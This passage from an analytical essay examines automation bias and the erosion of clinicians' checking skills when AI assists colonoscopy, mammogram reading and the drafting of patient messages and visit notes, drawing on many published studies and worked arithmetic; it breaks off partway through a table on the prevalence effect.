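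Rough arithmetic suggests that outages alone are a weak reason to worry about deskilling. Taken at face value, the Polish decline means that unaided detection falls from 28.4% to 22.4%. If AI raises the original rate by a fifth, to 34.1%, a hospital's average detection rate is higher than before as long as the AI is on for slightly more than half of its colonoscopies. If the AI is on 99% of the time, the average is 34.0%, and deskilling barely lowers it. A hospital could also postpone non-urgent colonoscopies until the system is working again.

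The arithmetic assumes, though, that doctors whose unaided skills have weakened still do as well as before with AI. The Polish figures cast doubt on this, since the AI-assisted rate was 25.3% rather than 34%. At that rate, the hospital could not return to its starting rate however often it used AI. Differences in the patients may explain the lower figure, but weaker unaided skills could plausibly also reduce detection while the software is running. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov note that current devices do not warn doctors who leave part of the bowel wall unexposed or withdraw the camera too fast. They worry that doctors will look for the software's markings instead of for polyps.

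Finding some lesions also remains largely the doctor's job. After adjustment, the VA researchers found no improvement in the detection of sessile serrated lesions, which are flat and easily overlooked and can also lead to cancer. Misawa and colleagues did find an improvement in Japan (6.9% with AI against 4.5% without), so the effect varies, perhaps with the device. Where the software adds little, a doctor who has stopped searching independently will miss more of these lesions with the AI on. The adenoma detection rate will not reflect those misses because it usually excludes these lesions.

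The surgical analogy fails here because surgeons generally notice trouble during a keyhole operation, when the patient bleeds or the instrument won't reach. If both the doctor and the software miss a polyp, the mistake goes unnoticed until the patient is diagnosed with cancer years later. Chehade's profession could see complications decline and conclude that the old skill had become unnecessary. Endoscopists would need evidence about cancers to conclude the same, and there is little so far. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of new detection methods, notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI detection reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it. HMP Global Learning Network reports a conference study by Butt and colleagues in which 0.11% of patients developed cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21% before. That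 is encouraging, but the study compares patients from different periods, as the Polish study did, so discounting the Polish result for that reason would mean discounting this one too.

*Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomised trial, found that the additional adenomas doctors detected with AI were mainly tiny, and that the detection of advanced adenomas was about the same with and without it. A hospital that counts those tiny adenomas as a benefit when AI finds them can't consistently dismiss them as too small to matter when its doctors stop finding them unaided.

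Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI as separate indicators, and schedule some work with the AI switched off. Such an audit would have detected the Polish decline, whatever its cause, if the hospital had recorded its doctors' unaided detection rate before it introduced the software. A hospital that started measuring only after AI was in daily use would mistake 22.4% for its doctors' normal rate.

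## Mammogram readers who are shown a wrong AI score

Missed polyps could not be counted in the colonoscopy studies, but misses are easier to count in mammography, the X-ray screening of healthy women for breast cancer. Researchers can show radiologists old mammograms from women whose later history is known, alongside an AI's assessment, and measure how the radiologists respond when the assessment is wrong. Nearly all of these experiments last only a few sessions, so they can measure how strongly readers follow a wrong suggestion, but not whether they follow such suggestions more over months.

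### How a score changes the reading

A screening mammogram usually has four images, two of each breast. The reader searches them for masses, specks of calcium and other possible signs of cancer, and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Fewer than 1% of the women screened have cancer. Readers may also rate the mammogram on a standard scale called BI-RADS, where 1 means normal and 5 means cancer is very likely. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, which American clinics don't routinely do. AI software scores the whole examination, marks the areas it rates as suspicious, or does both.

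Readers can anchor on an AI score, starting from it and adjusting too little. Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan tested this on six breast radiologists, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The team shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category without telling the radiologists. The radiologists followed the altered advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before deciding. When they saw it only after their own first reading, they switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 33.9% of cases.

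Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, advises trainees to form their own reading before they open the AI's output, and calls this the easiest protection available. His team's figures suggest that it offers little protection, but it does leave the record of initial decisions that the thyroid review in the first section recommends.

AI marks also affect where radiologists look. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked radiologists' eyes as they read mammograms with and without AI. With AI, the radiologists looked longer at the flagged areas and less at the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. This is efficient when the cancer is in a flagged area, and Hall (2025) reports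 that the 12 radiologists' overall accuracy improved slightly. But looking less at the rest of the breast can make a cancer there easier to miss.

A low score or an unmarked image can also reassure radiologists. In a German screening programme, they spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms that the software had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those it left unclassified, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Some of that difference is surely justified, because the tagged mammograms are easier on average. But radiologists also spend less time on cancers that the software has wrongly tagged as normal.

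### Deliberately wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, ran an early experiment on how radiologists respond to wrong AI advice. They asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with the help of what they presented as an AI system. To build trust, the suggested category was correct for the first ten mammograms. It was wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

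The table gives the share of mammograms each group rated correctly. The last two columns combine the two measured rates to show average accuracy if the AI were wrong 30% of the time, as it was in those 40 cases, or 5% of the time.

| Readers' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong | Average, AI wrong 30% of the time | Average, AI wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 61.7% | 76.7% |
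| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64.4% | 78.5% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71.3% | 80.5% |

With an AI that errs 5% of the time, the three groups' averages lie within four percentage points of each other. Yet the inexperienced readers would still get only one in five of the AI's errors right, while the very experienced ones would get nearly half. A department that tracked average accuracy would hardly notice the difference. (The calculation assumes that readers would treat a better AI as they treated this one. They would probably trust it more.)

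The experiment did not measure how the same radiologists read without suggestions, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The gap between the two middle columns therefore combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. A wrong category also does not necessarily mean a missed cancer. Every reader saw the ten correct suggestions first, so nobody knows how much they contributed, although they are the part of the design closest to how trust might build up at work.

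Experience has also helped in later experiments, but unevenly. In Pesapane's study, the least experienced readers followed altered advice in 41.7% of cases when they saw it first, and the most experienced did so in 30.0%. Each group had only two radiologists. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* covers nine readers of brain scans. When the AI wrongly marked a bulging artery, inexperienced readers rated 23.3% of the scans as unremarkable, down from 63.3% without AI. That share didn't change for the very experienced readers. Dratsch and colleagues likewise found that inexperienced readers differed most from the others when the AI suggested too high a category.

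Explanations may also help. When Pesapane's team added heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI, the radiologists followed wrong advice about half as often, in 17.8% of cases when they saw it first and 17.2% when they saw it second. However, the heatmaps always came in the last of three rounds with the same 200 mammograms, so familiarity may explain some of the improvement. Jabbour's team found much less benefit, as AuntMinnieEurope reports in *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Clinicians who saw biased AI predictions were right 61.7% of the time without explanations and 63.9% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

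### When the software marks nothing

A reader can examine a wrong mark and reject it. When the AI misses a cancer, nothing on the screen prompts a second look, and experience seems to protect the reader less.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied ten readers from Britain's national breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, read the same 60 with it. The AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers. The median reader caught 71% of those 14 (about ten) without the AI and 39% (five or six) with it.

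The eye-tracking data seem to explain only part of the mechanism, although Pesapane writes that they explained it. On the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' gaze paused 0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. This fall of about 6% looks too small to account for a drop of nearly half in the cancers they detected, unless the few missing pauses were the important ones. Some readers may have looked straight at the tumour and dismissed it.

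Another result suggests that the readers' standard changed. On 14 normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, readers did better with AI, recalling 61% of the women instead of 79%. It is odd that false marks would make recall less likely, but if readers demanded more evidence in the second round, they would recall fewer women both with and without cancer. Low scores on some marks may also have reassured readers, much as an unmarked image does. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram on which the AI's marks had scores of 35% and 10%, and the number of readers who flagged something fell from six to two.

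Readers always saw the AI scores in the second round, and no comparison group read the images twice without them, so a change unrelated to the AI could explain some of the difference between rounds. Two-thirds of the women had cancer, a far higher share than in real screening.

A related pattern appears when the AI replaces the first of two readers. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the AI alone caught 83.6% of cancers and radiologists alone caught 84.3%. After the second reader's decision, the figures were 85.2% when the AI had read first and 90.7% when a radiologist had. The second reader seems to have added less to the AI's work than to a colleague's. This could be because the second reader deferred to the AI, or because both missed the same cancers.

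The readers in Taib's study had little experience of working with AI, so a habit built up over months can't be the cause. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes an editorial by Paola Clauser, who warns that radiologists who are used to a good AI may overlook a decline in its performance after a software update. She recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases. These tests would detect a decline in the AI's performance but not in the radiologists' own.

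### Computer-aided detection

Some evidence for Clauser's worry is more than twenty years old. The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection software for mammograms in 1998, and by 2008 American clinics used such software on 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*. The software marked so many areas as suspicious that radiologists in one study rejected 97.4% of the marks. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, which gives that figure, adds that the FDA required radiologists to read the images before looking at the marks, and that they were not supposed to disregard a finding because the software hadn't marked it.

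Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, tested what readers did when the software failed. Twenty British readers who had used the software in an earlier trial viewed 60 mammograms, 30 of them with cancer. The software had missed about a third of the cancers in the earlier trial, but the researchers chose the new set so that it missed two-thirds. The readers recalled 52% of the women with cancer. Surprised, the researchers showed the same mammograms to 19 other readers, who recalled 68% without the software.

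Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Of the other cancers that the software had left completely unmarked, readers with the software recalled 33% and readers without it recalled 54%. The two groups were different people, and the researchers could not assign them at random because they thought of the second group only after seeing the first group's results.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest two explanations. Readers may have stopped searching early when they saw no marks, or they may have noticed something ambiguous and dismissed it because it wasn't marked. The averages are consistent with both a shifted cut-off and some loss of sensitivity. Readers with the software wrongly recalled 10% of healthy women, and those without it 14%. By the formulas in the first section, $d'$ is 1.33 with the software and 1.55 without, and the cut-off with the software is 0.2 standard deviations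 further towards not recalling. Each change accounts for about half of the difference in catch rate. This split is rough, since the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant, and early stopping would also lower the measured $d'$.

Readers had reason to rely on a blank image. The software marked most healthy women's mammograms too, so the absence of marks was informative, at least while the software performed as the readers expected. Several readers did not notice when it stopped doing so, which should worry a hospital. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same share of cancers as before. Five found its marks more useful than in the earlier trial because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones.

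The earlier trial had 50 readers view 180 mammograms with and without the software, and found no significant average effect. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed its data and found two opposite effects. On the 45 easier cancers, the software raised the detection rate of the 44 less discriminating readers by 1.6 percentage points. On the 15 harder cancers, it lowered the detection rate of the six most discriminating readers by 14.5 points. That is about 32 detections gained and 13 lost out of 3,000 readings of cancers, too few to change the average much.

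That analysis was exploratory, and the researchers chose the cutoffs after seeing the data. Regression to the mean may also explain part of the result, because the six readers were selected for doing best without the software, although the researchers doubt that this had much influence. The finding is still plausible, because a strong reader might have found a difficult cancer that the software leaves unmarked, whereas a weaker reader would probably have missed it anyway. So although expertise made readers less likely to follow wrong suggestions in Dratsch's experiment, the software's misses may still reduce cancer detection most among a department's best readers.

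The software's results in everyday use were disappointing. A 2007 study of 43 facilities by Fenton and colleagues, reported in Contemporary OB/GYN, found that those using the software did 19.7% more biopsies but found no more cancers. According to Kaiser Permanente Washington's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015), a later comparison covering more than 625,000 mammograms and 271 radiologists found that the software improved no measure of accuracy. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, a randomised trial, was more favourable, concluding that one reader with the software could be an alternative to two readers without it. Pesapane's team thinks that over-reliance may have contributed more to the disappointing results than people recognised, but neither large comparison can separate its effect from that of the software's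 technical weaknesses.

### Better results in a Swedish trial

Modern AI has done much better. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the software sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers. About 90% of the mammograms went to a single radiologist, and the reading workload fell by 44.3%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

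The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

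The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out a 20% increase, and it narrowly did.

The first row looks more impressive than the second because AI-supported reading detected some 75 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. The rates imply about 340 cancers detected at screening in the AI group and 260 in the other, and about 82 and 93 interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers apparently would not otherwise have come to light within two years. Finding them early may well benefit the women, but it raises the detection share without showing that the readers missed fewer urgent cancers.

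The trial gives good reason to use AI in screening. It does not show that the radiologists remained good at catching what the AI missed, because it compares whole screening systems, and a good AI can make up for a less careful reader. Its main comparison also does not follow the same readers from their first months with the AI to their last.

### Interval cancers as a delayed check

Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are a better check on reviewers than most because they are discovered independently of the person who read the mammogram. A woman finds a lump, another doctor diagnoses the cancer, and somebody looks up her last screening, so the case is recorded even if the original reader has become lenient. Recall rates, reading times and agreement with the AI, by contrast, all depend on the reader's own behaviour.

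A British study shows why it is valuable for readers to judge mammograms independently of the AI. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an AI flagged 1,345 mammograms for an additional look. Senior readers recalled 55 of the women, found 11 cancers and dismissed the other flags, mostly quickly. The researchers took this as a sign that the readers could assess the AI critically and override it. They may be right, but readers who dismissed flags out of habit would also be quick. Knowing how many of the other 1,290 women were later diagnosed with cancer would help distinguish critical assessment from habit.

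Most interval cancers, however, do not result from a reader's mistake. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* cites studies in which only 16% to 27% of them showed an abnormality on the earlier images. If the share is a fifth and readers begin to miss twice as many visible cancers, the Swedish control group's interval cancer rate would rise only from 1.76 to about 2.1 per 1,000.

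No one could see that change in a single reader's results. Someone who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would have about nine interval cancers a year before the change and eleven after it, and chance alone moves such counts by about three. Detecting the difference reliably (with 80% power at the 5% significance level) would take nearly fifty years of that reader's work before the change, or about 430 interval cancers, and as many years after it. A national programme could detect the change, but only if many readers had drifted in the same direction.

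The results also arrive late. The last women joined the Swedish trial in December 2022, and the interval-cancer results appeared in January 2026. Britain screens less often, and *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* followed women there for 39 months. The first reader had caught 43.7% of the cancers counted over that period, and the AI on its own 54.1%. These figures can't be compared with the Swedish ones, because a longer follow-up counts more cancers that were small or absent at screening. By the time such figures appear, the hospital may have updated its AI several times.

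An interval cancer also reflects the combined performance of the reader and the AI. If the hospital kept the AI's output, it can at least find the cases in which the AI marked the tumour and the reader dismissed the mark. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined 18 interval cancers in women who had previously had breast surgery or had marker clips in the breast. The AI had located the cancer in only three. The diagnosis alone cannot show whether a radiologist working without AI would have seen anything in the other 15. To find out, the hospital would have to mix the old images with normal ones and give them to radiologists who know neither the outcome nor the AI's score.

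## Doctors checking AI-drafted messages and notes

Text that AI drafts for doctors is harder to recheck than a mammogram. A hospital can show an old mammogram to a new reader years later because the image is still on file. Checking a consultation note requires knowing what was said in the consultation, and the recording may no longer exist. The doctor's task is also closer to pure review than the radiologist's, because the draft is complete and she can send or sign it unchanged.

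### Replies to patients and notes of visits

Nearly 90% of US health systems have an online portal where patients can message their doctors. Use of messaging rose by 157% during the pandemic and has stayed high, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*. *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, in Medical Economics, reports that more than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians with their inboxes. The software drafts a reply, and the clinician sends it, edits it, or writes her own. Before sending a draft, she has to check it against the patient's message and record, and also against her own medical knowledge, since a draft can agree with the message and record but still give outdated vaccination advice.

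*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI scribes draft visit notes. A microphone records the consultation, speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript that separates the speakers, and a language model condenses the transcript into a draft note. The clinician reviews and approves the draft, which then enters the patient's record. To check it, she has to compare the text with the visit itself. Some products keep the recording or transcript and others don't, and the paper describes automatic deletion as preferable where appropriate. Deletion protects patients' privacy, but it means the clinician has to rely mainly on her memory to check the note, and it makes it hard to establish later which errors she missed.

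In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes and had a panel of AI models examine the resulting 565 notes. The panel verified at least one failure in 31.3% of the notes. Two of the products wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. One note replaced the ibuprofen a patient took for cramps with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy, which could lead a later doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. No doctor reviewed these notes for signature, so the study shows the errors a reviewer would face but not how many they would miss.

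### A simulation with four planted errors

Biro and colleagues tested doctors on AI-drafted replies to patients in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each received 18 patient messages with drafted replies, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*. The physicians edited the drafts as they saw fit and then "sent" them.

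Four of the drafts contained errors. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, and one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. Another missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error, according to epocrates. Only five addressed the ketoacidosis. On average, physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one caught all four.

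Medical Economics reports that between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Since 65% to 75% missed each error, between 20% and 40% must have edited the draft but left the error in. Anyone using a log of edits to measure review would count these physicians as active reviewers.

Afterwards, 95% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy, 80% that they reduced cognitive workload and 75% that they were safe to use. Only 70% agreed that they were accurate, so at least four physicians considered the drafts trustworthy but did not agree that they were accurate. These answers would have given a hospital very little sign that 19 of the 20 physicians had just sent a patient something wrong.

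The simulation tested these physicians only once, so it can't show whether they used to catch more errors. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians' vigilance may have declined because most of the drafts were fine, which would be a small drift within the session, but they didn't measure this. Every message came with a draft, so the results also don't show how many of these physicians would have missed the blood clot when writing from scratch. The patients were fictitious, and a doctor who knew the child might take more care, though one with many other messages waiting might take less.

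### Errors of omission

O'Kane and colleagues argue that omissions in notes drafted by AI scribes are harder for doctors to notice than false statements. A doctor can read a false statement and doubt it, but to notice that a note leaves out a penicillin allergy, she has to remember that the patient mentioned one. An expert quoted in The Hospitalist adds that a note with something missing still reads coherently.

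An omission can also be deliberate. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, found six omissions in 50 AI-drafted discharge notes, then compared them with notes that six emergency physicians had written by hand for the same cases. In 21 of the 36 handwritten notes, the physician had left out the same item. A doctor checking a draft therefore has to notice what is missing and decide whether it matters.

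The argument is convincing, but the evidence that people find omissions harder to catch is thin. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion paper by the team behind the census, has the most thorough tests, but its reviewers are AI judges, language models that read a transcript and a note and flag problems. The team built pairs of notes that were identical except for an error planted in one of them. Counting ties as half, eight designs of judge gave the faulty note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, compared with 50% for guessing.

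In practice, a judge sees a note without a complete version beside it. The table shows how some of the judges did on this harder task. The last column gives their sensitivity, calculated with the formula from the first section.

| What the AI judge does | Flags notes with an omission | Flags complete notes | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks that the transcript supports the note | 9.6% | 7.4% | 0.14 |
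| Also checks whether anything important is missing | 42.3% | 32.1% | 0.27 |
| Lists the facts in the transcript, then looks for each in the note (several steps) | 24.6% | 2.7% | 1.24 |
| Does the same within one step, with room to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% | 1.20 |

Telling the judge to look for omissions made it flag four times as many faulty notes, but also four times as many complete ones. It became much more likely to flag any note, but hardly better at distinguishing faulty notes from complete ones. Making it list the facts first did improve that ability, because it replaced the vague question of whether anything was missing with a series of specific ones. Even so, the best of these judges missed more than 60% of the omissions. On real scribe notes, the false alarm rate rose to 22% for the multi-step method and 44% for the one-step method, although some of these alarms may have been genuine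 errors missing from the census. The team reset the threshold only for the one-step method, which cut its false alarm rate to about 5% but left it catching 32% of the notes with an omission.

The companion paper didn't test this on people, but if it applies to doctors, a reminder to watch for omissions might only make them more suspicious, whereas a short list of items to look up (allergies, medicines, diagnosis, plan) might help them see more. Clinicians took part only to validate the paper's materials and results. For instance, a physician on the team reviewed ten notes on which two AI methods disagreed, and agreed with the fact-listing method every time.

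For evidence on human detection, Fox and colleagues cite Biro's simulation, in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. They tentatively conclude that only machine judges show the asymmetry and that people miss both kinds about equally. The simulation had only four planted errors, which is too few to settle this. Its omissions were also unusual, because the physician could see the warning signs by reading the patient's message alongside the draft. A fact missing from a consultation note may survive only in the doctor's memory, so its omission could well be harder to catch.

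Doctors do find omissions when asked to look. According to the census, physicians in a pilot by Taylor and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, evaluated 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and reported accidental omissions in 18% of them. The number of omissions they missed is unknown.

### Two counts of the same notes

The census also cites an August 2026 study by Bergman and colleagues, who work for a scribe vendor. They evaluated AI notes from 385 consultations in five countries. Clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of the notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4%. If each consultation produced one AI note, that is about 24 notes compared with 94.

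If the automated reviewer was right about all 94, the clinicians caught at most a quarter of the faulty notes. If the clinicians were right, about three-quarters of the automated flags were false alarms. The two percentages don't show which is true, or even whether the clinicians' 24 notes were among the 94.

The census gives a strong reason not to treat an automated count as the truth. Fox and colleagues had the same AI model review the same 1,295 suspected errors twice, changing only the instructions. The model upheld 9.3% when told to reject a suspected error if rejection was at all defensible, and 79.0% when told to apply the standard of an informal read before signing. The share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Even under the strict instruction, switching to a model from another developer roughly doubled the share of notes with an error, from 27.8% to 54.8%.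 Bergman's 24.4% would presumably also have been different with another model or other instructions.

But there is also evidence that 6.2% is too low. Fox and colleagues showed two clinicians, one of them an author, a sample of suspected errors along with the full notes and transcripts. The clinicians agreed that 32 of the 33 errors verified by the AI panel were genuine. They also judged all 13 that the panel had rejected to be genuine; these were mixed in without labels. So when someone pointed out a suspected error, these clinicians applied a stricter standard than the panel did. If Bergman's clinicians had similar standards, their low count probably reflects errors they missed rather than errors they tolerated.

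Alternatively, the two clinicians may simply have accepted whatever they were shown, since they called 45 of the 46 items "genuine". Fox and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't rule this out. Including a few plainly false error reports in the sample would have helped. Clinicians also disagree with one another about what counts as an error. In another study by Bergman and colleagues, ten clinicians judging whether flagged errors were genuine agreed only slightly better than chance (a coefficient of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement).

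The true error rate is probably nearer to 24.4% than to 6.2%, at least if "error" means something a clinician would want corrected on seeing it. If Bergman's clinicians caught one faulty note in three, as Biro's physicians did with faulty drafts, and raised no false alarms, then about 19% of the notes had errors when 6.2% were found to. This estimate is rough because it borrows a catch rate from a different task. The true rate could also be well above 24.4%, as Fox's lenient count was.

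When tracking error rates over time, consistent counting matters more than which reviewer is right. If a hospital rewords its automated reviewer's instructions, the error rate may jump even though the notes haven't changed. If clinicians count the errors and gradually become more lenient, the rate falls and the software appears to have improved.

### Evidence that review catches errors

The most encouraging result is in a study cited by O'Kane and colleagues, where human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. That is a fall of nearly 90%, far better than the one in three errors that Biro's physicians caught.

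The figure may not show how well doctors check notes on their own, though. It probably comes from the 2018 research that Mobius MD's *Are AI-generated clinical notes accurate* describes, in which both a transcriptionist and a physician reviewed the notes. If so, the transcriptionist, whose job was to find mistakes in text, may have caught many of the errors. Dictation is also easier to check than an AI scribe's draft. The doctor composed the note herself, so she knows what it should contain, and a misheard word often produces a sentence that looks wrong, whereas language models write fluent sentences even when the content is false.

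Song and colleagues provide evidence about doctors working alone on text from a language model. One of their 50 AI drafts recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six emergency physicians removed the invented treatment, and the one who left it in was the least experienced.

Five out of six is a good result, but it concerns a single error and is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The physicians also had an advantage that real reviewers lack, because they had already written notes on all 50 cases by hand and received the same cases with AI drafts after a break of only an hour. They were comparing each draft with their own recent account of the case, which may be the best possible preparation for spotting an invented splint.

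The same experiment shows that average ratings can hide the value of review. Independent physicians, who didn't know which notes had been edited, rated the untouched drafts slightly above the edited notes for completeness (4.34 against 4.23 out of 5) and correctness (4.45 against 4.38). Editing mainly made the notes more concise. It probably did little harm, since the raters agreed rather poorly about correctness and the differences were no longer significant when the analysis used only the first rating of each case. But a hospital that looked only at these averages might decide that it didn't need the reviewers. Five of them had removed a treatment that never happened, and one correction of that kind hardly changes an average over 300 notes.

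### Edit rates, time saved and satisfaction

Most hospitals have software logs that show how much of each draft the clinician changed, but don't plant errors or hire blinded raters. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* lists edit distance among the common measures in this research. Edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn the draft into the message sent.

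Edit rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because clinicians edit sound drafts to adjust the tone or cut a paragraph, and also correct some of the faulty ones. Suppose a clinician edits 38% of drafts at first and about 23% a year later. The table gives two hypothetical explanations for the drop.

| Per 1,000 drafts | At first | Later, better drafts | Later, weaker review |
|---|---|---|---|
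| Faulty drafts | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Faulty drafts corrected | 80 | 32 | 40 |
| Sound drafts edited for style | 300 | 200 | 192 |
| Edit rate | 38% | 23% | 23% |
| Faulty drafts sent | 20 | 8 | 60 |

In the good case, patients receive fewer than half as many faulty messages as before, and in the bad case they receive three times as many. Counting only the edits that correct real errors wouldn't help a hospital much in telling the two apart, because corrections fall from 80 to 32 in the good case and to 40 in the bad one. As with the steady escapes in the first section, the hospital would need to know how many drafts were faulty. The edit rate can also overstate how well people review, because an edit may leave the error untouched, as many did in Biro's simulation.

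Edits also partly reflect personal style. For five of the six physicians in Song's experiment, the edited notes were closer in wording to the AI draft than to the notes they had written by hand. The sixth changed so much that the edited notes were about equally close to both. Judged by edit distance, that physician would look like the most diligent reviewer, but the extra edits could also come from a preference for their own phrasing.

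*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the logs of 75 healthcare professionals in New York from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4% of the drafts, and the share rose from 12% to 20% after developers refined the prompts. Better drafts from the new prompts could plausibly explain the rise. The logs are evidence that clinicians' acceptance of drafts changed over time, but not evidence of calibration drift, because the share of drafts used doesn't measure whether clinicians were still catching the same share of errors.

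Time savings are ambiguous for a similar reason. Physicians in Song's study took a median of 32 seconds per note with a draft and 69.5 seconds without one, and NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message. A clinician can save time because she no longer has to type, which is the purpose of the tool, or because she signs drafts without checking them.

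The savings also seem too small to leave much room for careful checking. Ekstrom (2026), in *Beyond Time Saved*, cites a report that Kaiser Permanente's scribes saved nearly 16,000 hours of documentation over ten weeks. Spread over the more than 7,000 physicians in that deployment, this is less than 15 minutes each per week, which an extra minute of checking per note could use up. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study that compared AI replies with real ones from 146,000 patient conversations. The researchers warn that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than they would have spent writing the message, although they inferred this from the content of the drafts and did not time anyone. A department that has promised to save time therefore has an incentive, probably an unintended one, to welcome less careful checking when it should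 worry about it.

Patient satisfaction is an even weaker monitor. Patients can judge whether a reply is prompt, clear and kind, which AI drafts often are, but usually not whether it is correct. The parent of the child with ketoacidosis would have received a plausible message about a stomach virus and had no reason to complain until the child got worse. Patients are even less able to notice a missing line in a note that they may never read.

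Evaluations of AI scribes nevertheless concentrate on measures like these. Ekstrom examined six peer-reviewed evaluations of scribes in everyday use. Five systematically measured efficiency and clinician satisfaction, but none reported a structured comparison of AI notes with human ones or a long-term study of how the tools affect clinicians' thinking. Four of the six stated a follow-up period, which ranged from one month to about a year. The evaluation with the longest follow-up covered about 2.5 million consultations. That would have been ample for measuring whether doctors' review changed, if someone had checked a sample of signed notes against the recordings at the start and end.

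## Blood cells, airport bags and the effect of rare errors

As AI drafts improve, the people who check them see fewer errors, and that alone may lower the share of errors they catch. Psychologists call the underlying pattern the prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They have studied it for two decades, mostly in searches for weapons and tumours.

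### Rare weapons and rare tumours

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered displays, somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see, and told them after each answer whether they were right. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the displays did.

According to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, the leading explanation is that people who rarely find a target demand more evidence before they call something a target, and stop searching sooner when they have found nothing. Their sensitivity, measured as $d'$, usually changes much less.

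Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, objected that many of these misses happen because people press the wrong key. They asked 20 people to look for a tool among toys, birds and other objects, and let half the participants reverse their previous answer by pressing a key.

| Displays containing a tool | Tools missed, no corrections | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
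|---|---|---|
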